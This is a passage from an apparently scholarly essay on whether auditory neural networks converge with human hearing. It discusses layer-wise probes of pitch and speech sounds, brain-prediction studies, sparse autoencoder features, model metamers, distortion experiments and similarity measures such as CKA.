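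noise-corrected variance explained = r(v, v̂)² / (r_v · r_v̂)

Here v is the voxel's measured response to the test sounds and v̂ is the predicted one. The reliabilities r_v and r_v̂ are how consistent the measurements and the predictions each are across repeated scans. If v and v̂ have a correlation of 0.6, the uncorrected figure is 0.6², or 36%. With reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, the corrected figure is 0.36/0.56, or 64%.

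A high figure can still mislead, because the regression uses whichever features help and ignores the rest. The features it uses need only correlate with what drives the voxel. If most of the sounds with a clear pitch were speech, a network's speech features could predict a voxel that responds to pitch.

### Early stages

In a network that starts from a cochleagram, the early stages mainly describe how energy is spread across frequency. *A Task-Optimized Neural Network Replicates Human Auditory Behavior, Predicts Brain Responses* (Kell, Yamins and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on two tasks, both with background noise: identifying the word in the middle of a two-second clip from 587 options, and identifying the genre of a piece of music from 41. The tasks shared the first seven layers, then the network split into a five-layer branch for each.

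Kell and colleagues could recover a sound's frequency spectrum best from the first layers and less well from each later one. They could recover the sound's modulations, meaning how quickly its energy varies over time and how finely it varies across frequency, best from intermediate layers. Tuning to frequency and modulation also explains some of the responses in primary auditory cortex, the first cortical area to process sound.

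Part of this resemblance is built in, since a cochleagram already separates frequencies. Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, shuffled the learned weights within each stage of their networks. This made the networks much worse at predicting most kinds of brain response, but not responses that reflect frequency tuning.

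Networks that receive the raw waveform don't have this advantage. Conv-TasNet learns its own filters, yet like people, it distinguishes tones more finely at low frequencies than at high ones. Google's language model Gemma-4-12B is a more extreme case because it has no separate audio encoder. It cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond pieces, applies one linear operation to each, and passes the results to the language model's 48 layers.

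In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of Gemma on recordings of American speakers. At the input, the probe predicted fundamental frequency (F0) no better than always guessing the average (R² = −0.02, where 1 is perfect). By layer 4, R² had reached 0.93, so a few layers are enough to make F0 easy to decode linearly, even though pitch was not explicitly encoded in the input.

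It is less clear how much of this the network had to learn. Rahul and colleagues also trained probes on shuffled labels, which showed that the probes weren't just memorising, but not what they would find in an untrained Gemma. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) followed two speech networks, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, from the first hundred steps of training. Both learn from the waveform without labels, by predicting hidden stretches of speech from their surroundings. F0 was readable almost from the start, and at every checkpoint it was easiest to read from the first of the twelve layers. A successful F0 probe is therefore weak evidence that training caused a network to represent pitch.

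### Middle stages

As training continued, F0 in hertz became harder to read from the middle layers of both networks. HuBERT's eighth layer ended with an R² of about 0.69, compared with 0.89 in the lowest layers. Tanibata and colleagues also measured relative pitch, meaning whether a speaker's voice was above or below that speaker's own median at each moment. This was slightly easier to read from the middle layers, which makes sense for speech, since a question can rise in pitch in a deep voice or a high one. The advantage was small, with F1 scores (which penalise both misses and false alarms and have a maximum of 1) between about 0.80 and 0.86 in all twelve layers.

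*Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders* (2026) reports that probes could recover pitch and tempo throughout the 21 decoder layers of RAVE, a network that generates music, so pitch isn't always confined to particular layers. On natural recordings, nonlinear probes recovered noticeably more than linear ones, so the apparent strength of a representation depends partly on the probe.

Results for onsets depend on the type of onset. Tanibata and colleagues' probes could find the boundaries between speech sounds after only 100 training steps, with F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.68. The scores rose to only 0.76 for HuBERT and 0.79 for wav2vec 2.0 and varied little between layers, probably because a boundary is a local change in the sound. Word onsets are harder to find because speakers don't usually pause between words. In Gemma, they were easiest to read at layer 11, where the identity of speech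 sounds was also easiest to read. Only the first type of onset, a physical change in the sound, resembles the grouping cue, and none of these probes tested whether several components had started together.

The evidence for harmonicity has the same problem. The F0 probes used recordings of one person speaking at a time, so every partial belonged to the same voice. A network could track how often the whole wave repeats without representing any relation between individual partials. To show that a stage represents harmonicity as a grouping cue, a probe would have to identify which partials in a mixture share an F0.

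Networks also differ in where they represent the talker. *INSPIRE* (2026) found that voices were easiest to match using the lower to middle layers of large versions of HuBERT and a similar network, WavLM. In Gemma, speaker identity is also most readable in early to middle layers, and much less so later. But in Kell and colleagues' network, speaker identification kept improving until the last layer, even though the network wasn't trained to identify speakers. Griffith and colleagues' cued networks also kept talker information into late stages, where they needed it to follow the right voice.

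Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, examined 11 speech networks. For several speaker attributes, the networks' intermediate layers gave better results than representations designed to identify speakers. A network can therefore learn a good deal about voices without speaker labels.

### Late stages

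The representation of speech-sound identity, unlike that of F0, depends heavily on training. After 100 training steps, the best F1 score Tanibata and colleagues measured for telling 38 speech sounds apart was about 0.18. By the end of training, it was 0.76 for HuBERT and 0.83 for wav2vec 2.0. Scores were highest in the upper-middle layers and fell in the last few, which specialise in the training task.

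HuBERT's training also shows that the sounds alone don't determine how deep in a network a category appears. One network learns to predict labels made by clustering simple acoustic measurements. A second network then starts from scratch and learns to predict labels made by clustering the outputs of the first network's sixth layer. After 250,000 updates to each network, speech sounds were easiest to identify from layer 5 of the first and layer 9 of the second. Both networks had the same recordings, architecture and type of task, so the difference must come from the labels.

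Words become easier to classify from later layers, especially when there is noise. Kell and colleagues could classify words spoken in quiet fairly well from intermediate layers, but for words in noise, accuracy kept improving into later layers. The later layers also responded less to steady, noise-like sounds than to changing ones, as did human auditory cortex outside the primary area. Suppressing steady background sound is useful to almost any listener, so this is a plausible case of convergence.

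Acoustic detail, meanwhile, becomes harder to decode in deeper layers. These results for Gemma, from Rahul and colleagues, are R² scores for F0 and loudness and F1 scores for the other two properties.

| Property | Best layer | Score at best layer | Score at layer 48 | Score with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | 4 | 0.93 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| Loudness | 5 | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| Voiced or unvoiced | 7 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
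| Speech sound (57 kinds) | 11 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Even the speech sounds fade, presumably because they are of little use to a language model once it has identified the words. But a low linear-probe score doesn't prove that the information is gone, since the network may encode it in a form that the probe can't decode. Kell and colleagues found that acoustic features faded faster in their trained network than in one with random weights, so training contributes to the decline. Model metamers are a better test of what a stage has discarded, because they don't depend on a choice of probe.

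### Comparing stages with the brain

Kell and colleagues claimed that network stages line up with regions of auditory cortex. They used brain scans of eight people listening to 165 two-second everyday sounds. The network explained 69.9% of the noise-corrected variance in a typical voxel, compared with 55.1% for a standard model with fixed frequency and modulation filters. Intermediate layers best predicted primary auditory cortex, while deeper layers best predicted the areas around it.

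This pattern remained when Kell and colleagues used only the 113 sounds that were neither speech nor music, so it wasn't simply a result of training the network on those two categories, which activate areas outside primary cortex. It disappeared when they gave the network random weights, so the layered architecture alone doesn't explain it either.

Tuckute and colleagues tested whether the result holds more generally by comparing 19 networks on the same 165 sounds, using the original scans and scans of 20 more people. Other groups had built nine of the networks for purposes such as transcribing speech, captioning audio, removing noise and separating talkers. The researchers trained the other ten, five with each of two architectures. For each architecture, they trained separate networks to recognise words, speakers, everyday sounds and musical genres, and a fifth on the first three tasks together.

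Fifteen of the 19 networks predicted brain responses better than the fixed filters did, including all ten of the main networks that Tuckute and colleagues trained. The four that didn't were among the nine built elsewhere, so a network can be good at an audio task without resembling the brain. The nine differed in too many ways to identify the cause, but a lack of background noise in training is one likely factor. Three of them were speech recognisers trained on clean speech, and they did worse than all ten of the main networks. When Tuckute and colleagues retrained their word and speaker networks without noise, the predictions became worse in every comparison.

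In nearly all of the 15 successful networks, later stages best predicted the areas outside primary cortex. Shuffling the weights removed this pattern. However, the three areas outside primary cortex did not differ clearly from one another. A second method compared which pairs of sounds produce similar activity in the network and in the brain. It showed the same overall pattern, but the best stage for a given region was often different. Across networks and regions, the best stages from one method explained only 21% of the variation in those from the other, although each method gave nearly the same results for both groups of listeners. The evidence therefore supports a general order from primary to later areas, but not a match between particular stages and particular regions.

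The training task also affected which brain responses a network predicted best. Earlier work had found that six patterns of response account for most of the activity in auditory cortex, including one each for pitch, speech and music. Networks trained to recognize everyday sounds best predicted the responses to pitch and music. Those trained to recognize words or speakers best predicted the responses to speech, although in one comparison the advantage was not statistically significant. Networks trained on several tasks predicted each pattern about as well as the best network trained on a single task.

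The networks for words, speakers and everyday sounds were trained on the same recordings and differed only in the labels they had to predict. Sharing the same recordings was therefore not enough to make them equally brain-like in every respect. The everyday-sound labels included many instruments and genres, so the network that best matched human responses to music had also been trained on the largest number of human-defined music categories.

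The findings on labels are slightly different for speech. *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* compared speech networks with activity from the auditory nerve to speech cortex, and found that networks trained without labels matched it at least as well as those trained with labels. Networks trained on English or Mandarin also predicted cortical responses in native speakers of the same language. So at least some of what deep layers share with the brain must come from learning a language, not from general properties of sound.

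None of these brain comparisons tests grouping. Kell's and Tuckute's groups played single recognisable sounds and averaged network and brain activity over each one, which removes the moment-to-moment information about which components start or change together. Tuckute and colleagues also estimated that the brain responses to the 165 sounds varied along the equivalent of only about five to nine independent dimensions. Many different ways of representing sound could therefore fit those responses fairly well.

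### Grouping cues learned without labels

Chakrabarty and Elhilali looked for grouping cues more directly. The first level of their network has 400 units that learn to reconstruct patches of sound about 30 milliseconds long from an imitation of the cochlea's output. The second level learns patterns over 30 to 600 milliseconds. Both levels learned without labels from recordings of speech, animals, streets and other everyday sounds. The third level follows the rule of temporal coherence rather than learning from these recordings. It strengthens the connection between units that are active together and weakens it between those that are not.

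After training, some first-level units responded to regularly spaced frequency bands, as in a harmonic sound, and others to sudden onsets. Chakrabarty and Elhilali then tested the whole model on a task from experiments on people, which is to notice a change in a 1,000 Hz tone while other tones play. Like human listeners, the model did better when the target was out of tune with the other tones or started at a different time.

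Switching off the harmonicity units made the model much worse at separating a mistuned target and at recognising spoken numbers and colours in noise. It could still separate alternating high and low tones, which differ in frequency anyway. Switching off the onset units made it worse at separating a target that started at a different time from the other tones. But it became better at separating a mistuned target that started with them, as one would expect if the model had been using the shared onset to group the tones.

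This is evidence that the network uses these cues internally, though it isn't quite a test of the original network, because the researchers retrained the second level each time they removed units from the first. The experiment shows that the second level couldn't fully replace the missing cues even after retraining.

Chakrabarty and Elhilali's model learned the features that grouping needs from everyday sound alone, but they built in the rule that turned those features into groups. When they removed the third level, the model could no longer separate the target at all, even though it still had its harmonicity and onset units.

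### Finding features and changing them

In larger networks, one unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for meaningful patterns across many units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a stage's activity x as a long list of features f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from the list:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁),  x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training adjusts the weights W and biases b to make the reconstruction x̂ close to x, while σ keeps only the strongest features. Researchers then try to identify what each feature represents from the sounds that activate it.

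Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, did this for every encoder layer of HuBERT and of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Each layer had 6,144 features, with about 50 active at a time. Some features responded to laughter, whispering or particular speech sounds, and two in HuBERT's eleventh layer marked the beginning and end of speech. In the last layer of each network, at least one active feature had the right label about 90% of the time, but this is a lenient test because so many features are active at once. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes a similar approach to networks that compress audio, linking their features to pitch, loudness and timbre.

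Aparin and colleagues also compared the features of the two networks, counting two features as a match if both were active for largely the same sounds. In the last layer, only 180 of 6,144 features, or about 3%, had a match in the other network. This suggests that the networks don't share a set of categories, but the method isn't very consistent even within one network. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the same HuBERT layer, about 51% of the features reappeared in the last layer and only 7% in the first. Two networks could also contain the same information even if their autoencoders divide it into different features. Still, 3% is far below 51%, so the networks probably do differ, as one might expect from their different training data and tasks.

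Some of the features affect Whisper's output. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. Aparin and colleagues found 100 features that predicted these mistakes and shifted them in the opposite direction. Across three collections of non-speech sounds, the average false detection rate fell from 37% to 11%, while the word error rate on clean speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the shift nearly eliminated the false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

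The same researchers almost entirely erased the spoken letter "A" by removing about 19% of the features, while other vowels remained recognisable. But they measured this with a classifier rather than the network's own output, so the result locates the information but doesn't show that the network uses it. They also found features that correlate with electrical activity recorded from the scalps of 19 people listening to audiobooks. Many of these features respond to particular vowels, which are speech categories rather than groupings of partials.

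### The missing "same source" variable

None of the works cited here found a unit or direction that represents "these components belong together" in a network that hadn't been built or trained to have one. The third level of Chakrabarty and Elhilali's model has a connection strength for each pair of units, but those connections were part of the design. Deep clustering gives similar vectors to points in a mixture that belong to the same talker, but it was trained to do so. Some attention heads direct audio language models to a chosen speaker, but researchers tested them on people speaking in turn, with no overlapping sound to divide.

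Current methods could easily miss such a variable. In both deep clustering and the coherence model, belonging together is a relation between two parts of the activity, so no single unit needs to represent it. Naming features automatically is also unlikely to reveal it. *AR&D* (2026) describes a system that names the features of audio language models by captioning the recordings that activate them most and summarising the captions. Aparin and colleagues also used captions, and a feature for the sound "ba" was labelled "a man is speaking". A caption describes what is in a recording, and probably wouldn't mention that two of its partials belong together.

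A better search would start with a probe for pairs. Suppose hᵢ and hⱼ are a stage's activity at the places that respond to frequencies i and j. A probe could learn a matrix M such that the score

s = hᵢᵀ M hⱼ

is high when the two components come from the same source and low when they don't. The frequencies alone must not give away the answer. Components at 600 and 1,000 Hz, for example, could both belong to a voice with an F0 of 200 Hz, or they could belong to two voices with F0s of 150 and 250 Hz. The other partials present would determine which.

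A successful probe might only be comparing F0s. To rule this out, researchers could train it on sounds where harmonicity determines the grouping, then test it without retraining on sounds where only onset time determines the grouping. A probe that relies on pitch would fail this test, and one that relies on onset would fail the reverse test. A probe that relies on a representation of common source should pass both.

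The last step would be to change the network's activity, and Darwin and Sutherland's vowel experiment offers a good way to do it. Their added 500 Hz tone pushed the vowel towards /e/ only when it didn't start before the vowel. If a network shows the same effect, researchers could copy only the suspected "same source" pattern from its activity for the early tone into its activity for the simultaneous one. The network's answer should then move back towards /I/. Copying all the activity wouldn't show whether that pattern caused the change, since it would also carry over all the other information about the early tone.

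A weaker response to the 500 Hz tone could produce the same shift, as neural adaptation might in people. Darwin and Sutherland's added 1,000 Hz tone would also help test for this, because it made listeners hear more of the early tone as part of the vowel. The suspected pattern should therefore change when the 1,000 Hz tone is present, and copying that change should move the network's answer partly back towards /e/.

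This approach suits networks that keep frequencies in separate places, as many networks with a cochleagram input do in their early layers. HuBERT and Gemma combine all frequencies at each moment into one list of numbers, so researchers would first have to find which part of the list represents each partial. Even a network that handles mixtures well might have no variable that records which components belong together. Griffith and colleagues' networks, for example, follow a talker by amplifying features that resemble the cue, and could in principle do so without grouping components.

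## Do networks and people treat the same sounds as equivalent?

Networks and people often don't treat the same sounds as equivalent. In the late stages of a network trained to recognise words, a sound that people hear as noise can produce almost the same activity as a spoken word. Most of these false matches are specific to one network, since other networks usually fail to recognise the word too. Networks also agree with one another more on broad categories than on fine distinctions, though how much they agree depends heavily on the measure.

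Learners form categories by ignoring some differences between sounds as well as by detecting particular features. Suppose one learner recognises the word "water" from the way its resonances move, and another from the total energy in a few frequency bands at certain moments. These cues occur together in real speech, so both learners could label every ordinary recording correctly. They would disagree only about artificial sounds that have the right energies without the resonances. Griffith and colleagues found that their networks resembled listeners, but they tested mixtures of real voices and everyday sounds, so their results can't rule out a difference of this kind.

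### How to make a model metamer

*Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019) described a way to find such sounds without guessing in advance what a network ignores. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applied it to many more networks.

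The procedure starts by recording the activity A that a natural sound produces at some stage. It then feeds the network faint white noise, which produces a different activity A′, and calculates

mismatch = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a list of numbers. For every sample of the noise waveform, gradient descent works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the mismatch, and moves the sample slightly in the direction that lowers it. The network itself doesn't change. After 24,000 such steps, the noise has become a model metamer.

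Suppose a stage has a single unit that adds up the energy in two frequency channels, and a recording with energies of 4 and 6 gives it an activity of 10. Starting from noise with energies of 1 and 0, gradient descent raises both by the same amount, because both have the same effect on the sum, and stops at 5.5 and 4.5. The activity is again 10, but the first channel is still stronger by 1, as it was in the noise. Whatever doesn't affect the stage's activity stays as it was in the noise, so people who listen to a metamer can hear what the stage has discarded.

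Gradient descent never reaches a perfect match, so Feather and colleagues discarded poor matches. To be kept, a metamer had to match the original more closely, on three measures, than a million random pairs of training recordings matched each other, and the network had to identify the same word in the metamer as in the original. A match at one stage produces a match at every later stage, but earlier stages can still respond differently.

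### What listeners hear

The audio experiments used two networks that take a cochleagram as input and name the word in the middle of a two-second clip. Twenty people did the same task with natural speech and with metamers from different stages of the networks, choosing among 793 words.

Listeners could recognise metamers from early stages, which still resembled the original recordings. They did much worse with metamers from late stages, which sounded like noise, although the networks still identified the right words. Ten image networks gave the same result. In 2025, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* confirmed it for late layers of single image networks and also tried matching several networks at once.

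Feather and colleagues used a lenient test, asking only whether people heard the same word in the metamer and the original, not whether the two sounded identical. A network trained only on words doesn't need to preserve the talker's pitch, for example, so people could easily tell its metamers apart from real speech even if it recognised words exactly as they do. Passing would have meant little, since a system that left its input unchanged would also pass, but a network that fails can't be a full account of how people recognise words.

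Training on word labels rewards a network for discarding everything but the word, but this probably isn't the only cause of the mismatch, because four image networks trained without labels also had late-stage metamers that people could hardly recognise. These networks had learned to respond similarly to different versions of one picture, such as two crops, which also taught them to ignore some differences, though not the same ones that people ignore.

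Adversarial training reduced the gap. Researchers repeatedly find the tiny change to a sound that most misleads the network, then train the network to give the right answer anyway. When they changed the waveform this way, people recognised the trained networks' metamers better in four of five comparisons. Changing the cochleagram instead helped more. Random changes of the same size didn't have this effect, so the benefit doesn't come simply from training on noisier examples. Robustness itself doesn't explain the benefit either, because among adversarially trained networks, those that were hardest to mislead didn't have clearly more recognisable metamers.

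Another change was to reduce aliasing, in which different patterns become identical because they are sampled too coarsely. This can happen in many networks because they keep only every second or third value between stages without smoothing first. If a stage samples ten times a second, a pattern that repeats nine times a second gives the same values as one that repeats once a second. In the 2019 experiments, Feather and colleagues reduced aliasing in their audio networks, and people recognised more of the metamers, though still not those from the deepest layers. No change in either set of experiments made late-stage metamers as recognisable as natural sounds.

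### Whether other networks hear the word

Feather and colleagues tested whether networks had all learned the same non-human category by presenting each network's metamers to all the other networks for the same sense. If they had, the other networks should recognise a metamer even when people hear it as noise. Other networks generally didn't recognise metamers from the late stages of an ordinary image network. Metamers from ordinary audio networks transferred somewhat better, perhaps because all the audio networks shared the same artificial cochlea. Across 144 stages of the audio networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised.

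This is more encouraging for the natural abstractions hypothesis than the failures of recognition suggest. Each network seems to have learned something that it shares with people and other networks, along with many equivalences of its own. Adversarial training makes a network's metamers easier for people and other networks to recognise, so it seems to remove some of the equivalences specific to that network. However, the audio networks were variants of two architectures, all trained to name words from cochleagrams, and they might share less with networks trained to do something else.

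The depth at which a network stops agreeing with people also depends on what it was trained to do. *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?* (2026) compared networks with human judgements of how alike two voices sound. Agreement with people increased steadily with depth in AudioGen, which generates sounds from written descriptions, but peaked in the middle layers and then fell in a network trained to label everyday sounds. The paper suggests that the labelling network comes to represent a voice as an event such as speech or laughter, while generating sound requires the details of the voice's timbre. If so, late layers don't have to discard what people hear, but a network that only has to output a label can do so and still perform its task.

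Comparisons with the brain can miss these differences. *Better audio representations are more brain-like* (2025) reports that networks that do better on audio tasks resemble auditory cortex more closely, and treats this as support for the Platonic representation hypothesis. But among the 17 audio networks that Feather and colleagues compared, how well a stage predicted brain responses was unrelated to how well people recognised its metamers (correlation −0.06). People were scanned while listening to natural sounds, and equivalences specific to a network may never matter for those sounds.

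### Would people fail the same test?

Researchers didn't design these sounds to fool people. If they could optimise noise against one listener's auditory system, perhaps that person would hear a word in it and everyone else would hear a hiss. It would then be normal for any system that recognises sounds to treat some sounds as equivalent that other systems tell apart, and the metamers wouldn't be evidence of a special difference between networks and people.

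Feather and colleagues take this possibility seriously but say it is hard to test, because their procedure needs complete access to a system's internal responses. Their main argument against it is that several changes to training and architecture greatly reduced the networks' private equivalences, so a recogniser needn't have so many. But every network they tested kept some, and the fact that people could have fewer doesn't show that they do.

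Human metamers include different mixtures of wavelengths that look like the same colour and different stretches of noise that sound like the same texture. These cases mostly show what human senses have in common. Auditory illusions do too, but psychologists study them partly because most listeners experience them, so they are a poor way to find equivalences specific to one listener.

Multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration (*MAME*, 2026) uses people's responses to guide the search for visual metamers, so it doesn't need access to the brain. A version for sound could help settle the question if researchers played one person's metamers to other people. If the others heard the same word as that person, people would share their equivalences more than ordinary networks share theirs.

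It is also possible that the brain discards much less than these networks do. Feather and colleagues suggest that it might represent the word and the talker along separate directions, so that a listener can identify either one without losing the other. Such a system would recognise a word in any voice without making the voices equivalent. Training on several tasks at once might move a network towards the same arrangement, because a network that has to name both word and talker must keep information about both.

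### Distortions that people tolerate

Metamer experiments take sounds that a network treats as the same and test whether people do too. Other experiments work in reverse, testing networks on distorted speech that people can still understand. Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022), in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, collected seven such distortions from decades of human experiments and used them to test convolutional, recurrent and transformer recognisers. They varied the strength of each distortion widely and checked whether the networks' performance curves had the same shape as the human ones, rather than whether the values matched exactly.

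| Distortion | What happens to the speech | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | Samples change places within short windows | Fail quickly as windows get longer | Same pattern; words are lost at about 2 ms |
| Local reversal | Each short window plays backwards | Near perfect at 5–50 ms, partly intelligible beyond 100 ms | Closely similar |
| Time warping | Speech speeds up or slows down at the same pitch | Cope up to a factor of 3 or 4, less well when it speeds up | Same curve, including the asymmetry |
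| Mosaic speech | Energy is averaged in blocks, like a pixelated picture | Do better than with local reversal | Same advantage |
| Chimaeric speech | Noise replaces either the slow changes in loudness or the fine detail in each band | More bands help in one case and hurt in the other | Same pattern |
| Interruptions | Noise or silence covers regular stretches | Do worst when the stretches are moderately short | Differ from one another |
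| Repackaging | Speech speeds up, with silences inserted | Recover when the silences restore the original timing | All get worse |

The first five rows are good evidence that networks and people behave alike, since nobody had trained the networks on these distortions, but weaker evidence that they use the same method. As Adolfi and colleagues point out, the curves may mostly reflect where speech carries its information. Reversing 20 milliseconds of sound leaves its frequencies almost unchanged, so any recogniser that relies on frequencies will still work. This is only partly an objection to the natural abstractions hypothesis, which says that learners will come to rely on the same informative features. But two learners could both rely on frequencies and still categorise sounds differently.

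The networks differed in how they handled interruptions. A transformer that took the raw waveform as input and was pretrained on unlabeled speech came closest to people, but its curve still differed noticeably from the human one.

In repackaging, an experimenter might squeeze 250 milliseconds of speech into 83 milliseconds, then add 167 milliseconds of silence before the next piece. Speech three times faster than normal is very hard to follow. The silence adds no information about the words, but people understand far more when each piece and its silence together last as long as the original piece. Every network did worse as the silences grew, at every setting Adolfi and colleagues tried.

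Competing explanations for why people recover have different consequences for convergence. One is that the brain samples speech using its own electrical rhythms, and the silences bring the pieces back into step with them. The networks would then fail because they lack a peculiarity of human brains that there is no reason to expect in other learners. Another is that listeners use the sharp rises in loudness that mark syllables, and the silences return these rises to their usual spacing. That spacing is a regularity of speech, so a network could in principle have learned it. Adolfi and colleagues thought that neither new training nor larger networks would fix the problem, and that the architecture would probably have to change.

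Their recognisers are now several generations old, so the results describe networks from 2022, not current ones. Whisper was trained on much more varied speech, but *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) found that its errors still don't rise and fall with speaking rate as those of human listeners do, and warns against using it as a substitute for them. *Exploratory Evaluation of Speech Content Masking* (2024) covered parts of recordings with noise, deleted them or reversed them. Whisper and another family of recognisers sometimes responded by repeating a word five or more times, which people don't usually do when they mishear a sentence.

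*AI-Guided Learning* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about a recogniser built on wav2vec 2.0. Between normal and double speed, its performance correlated with people's at 0.99. But that range included at most five speeds, and any two curves that fall fairly steadily over five points will have a correlation close to 1. At speeds slower than normal, people still performed well, but the recogniser no longer matched them closely.

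### Measuring agreement between networks

Comparing networks with one another requires no human listeners, and it tests the part of the hypothesis about learners in general. For each item, Huh and colleagues measured the share of its k nearest neighbours that two networks had in common, then averaged that share across items. A small example shows how much this score depends on the test set.

Suppose one network has learned to recognise words and another to recognise talkers. The test set contains Ann saying "water", Carl saying "water", a dog and an engine, and k is 1. Both networks pair the two voices, and suppose both also pair the dog with the engine. Every neighbour matches, so the score is 1. If we then add Ann and Carl each saying "window", the word network pairs Ann's "water" with Carl's "water", while the talker network pairs it with Ann's "window". All four speech recordings score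 0 and the other two still score 1, giving an average of 0.33. Two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, or 0.2 with n = 6 recordings. The score fell even though neither network changed, because the first test set contained no recordings that could reveal the difference between them.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found this effect on a large scale. On the 1,024 captioned images that Huh and colleagues had used, with k = 10, an image network and a language model scored 0.135, meaning they shared between one and two neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. When Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours among 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. Pairs of image networks, or of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. So networks can share close neighbours when they receive the same kind of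 data, but mostly don't otherwise.

The score stayed stable when k grew with the set to cover the nearest 1% of items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language networks share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

They also tested sound, using an audio network called Dasheng and 100,000 captioned recordings. Agreement with language models again fell as the set grew and stayed stable when k grew in proportion. More capable language models agreed essentially no more closely with the audio network, although they had shown closer agreement for images on the small set. The captions might explain this, because they were very short and may have left out most of what distinguishes the recordings. For images, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the link between agreement and capability reappears when captions are clean and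 informative enough.

A more direct comparison within audio uses centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Researchers tabulate how similar each network's activity is for every pair of inputs. CKA measures how closely two networks' tables match, with 1 for tables that are proportional to each other. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) used it on two independently trained speech recognisers. Their first layers scored 0.97 to 0.98, but by layer 16 the score had fallen to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the recording conditions. This resembles the metamer results, in which people and other networks had the most trouble recognising metamers made from late stages. The recognisers stayed most similar for distant and echoing speech, perhaps because those recordings had lost detail that the two networks would otherwise have represented differently.

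### How the measure affects the answer

Unrelated networks can get a high CKA score just because they are large. Having more units makes chance resemblance more likely, and the resulting score rises roughly in proportion to the number of units divided by the number of test items. Depth can also raise the reported score, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks will tend to have a higher top score even if they have nothing in common.

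Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the items, so that one network's response to the first picture is compared with the other's response to some random caption. They repeat the whole analysis many times, including the choice of the best layers, and find a threshold that unrelated responses rarely exceed. The corrected score is

(observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. An observed score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. With this correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA match with image networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Chance overlap between lists of neighbours doesn't depend on the number of units, so that measure had less to correct.

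Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction may have removed a real trend. The threshold for the best match across layers also depends on the size of the networks, and in one family of language models, applying it changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers at the middle or end of each network, the corrected CKA scores still rose with size. They conclude that large-scale convergence remains an open question, which seems right because the result depends so much on which layers are compared.

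Similarity measures can disagree about the same two networks. If one network stretches all the distances of another but keeps them in the same order, every list of neighbours stays the same while CKA can fall. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that a rise in one similarity score doesn't imply convergence in every respect. That paper proposed comparing the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two networks shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this apparently global measure mostly repeats a local one.

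Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that subtracting the average activity and scaling each response to the same size before comparison consistently increased agreement between networks. They also found that language networks agree more about common words than about rare ones, which they attribute to noise from scarce data. If the same is true of sound, networks should agree most about ordinary voices and least about sounds they rarely encountered in training, such as the inharmonic speech that many separation networks fail to separate.

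All of these tests are much less precise than the experiments on human grouping. Many listeners would hear a harmonic tone as one sound, but would hear two sounds if one partial were 3% out of tune. If both versions were added to a collection of speech, music and traffic, they would probably be each other's nearest neighbours in almost any network, whether or not that network separated the mistuned partial. A more useful test set would contain hundreds of similar tones that differ in mistuning and onset time. Two networks that divided sounds into the same sources should then give those tones similar neighbours, and researchers could compare these neighbours with listeners' judgements of which tones sound alike.

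## When should convergence be expected?

Networks differ from people in many ways at once, so most comparisons can't show why the two agree or disagree. Three sets of experiments avoid this problem by training the same kind of network repeatedly and changing one thing each time, such as the background noise or the simulated ear. The networks' hearing remained human-like under some of these changes but not others.

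### Pitch with altered sounds and ears

In *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics*, Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021) trained networks to estimate the F0 of 50-millisecond clips of speech and musical instruments in background noise. The networks took the output of a simulated auditory nerve as input and classified each clip into one of 700 narrow F0 ranges between 80 and 1,000 Hz. The researchers trained 400 architectures this way and studied the ten that performed best.

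They then ran five classic pitch experiments on these networks, using artificial tones that had not appeared in training. The networks reproduced the main human result in all five. Like people, they distinguished pitches much more finely when a tone included its low partials. Mistuning one low partial by a few per cent shifted the networks' pitch estimates, though by less than it shifts the pitch people hear. Across all 400 architectures, the more accurate networks behaved more like people in four of the five experiments.

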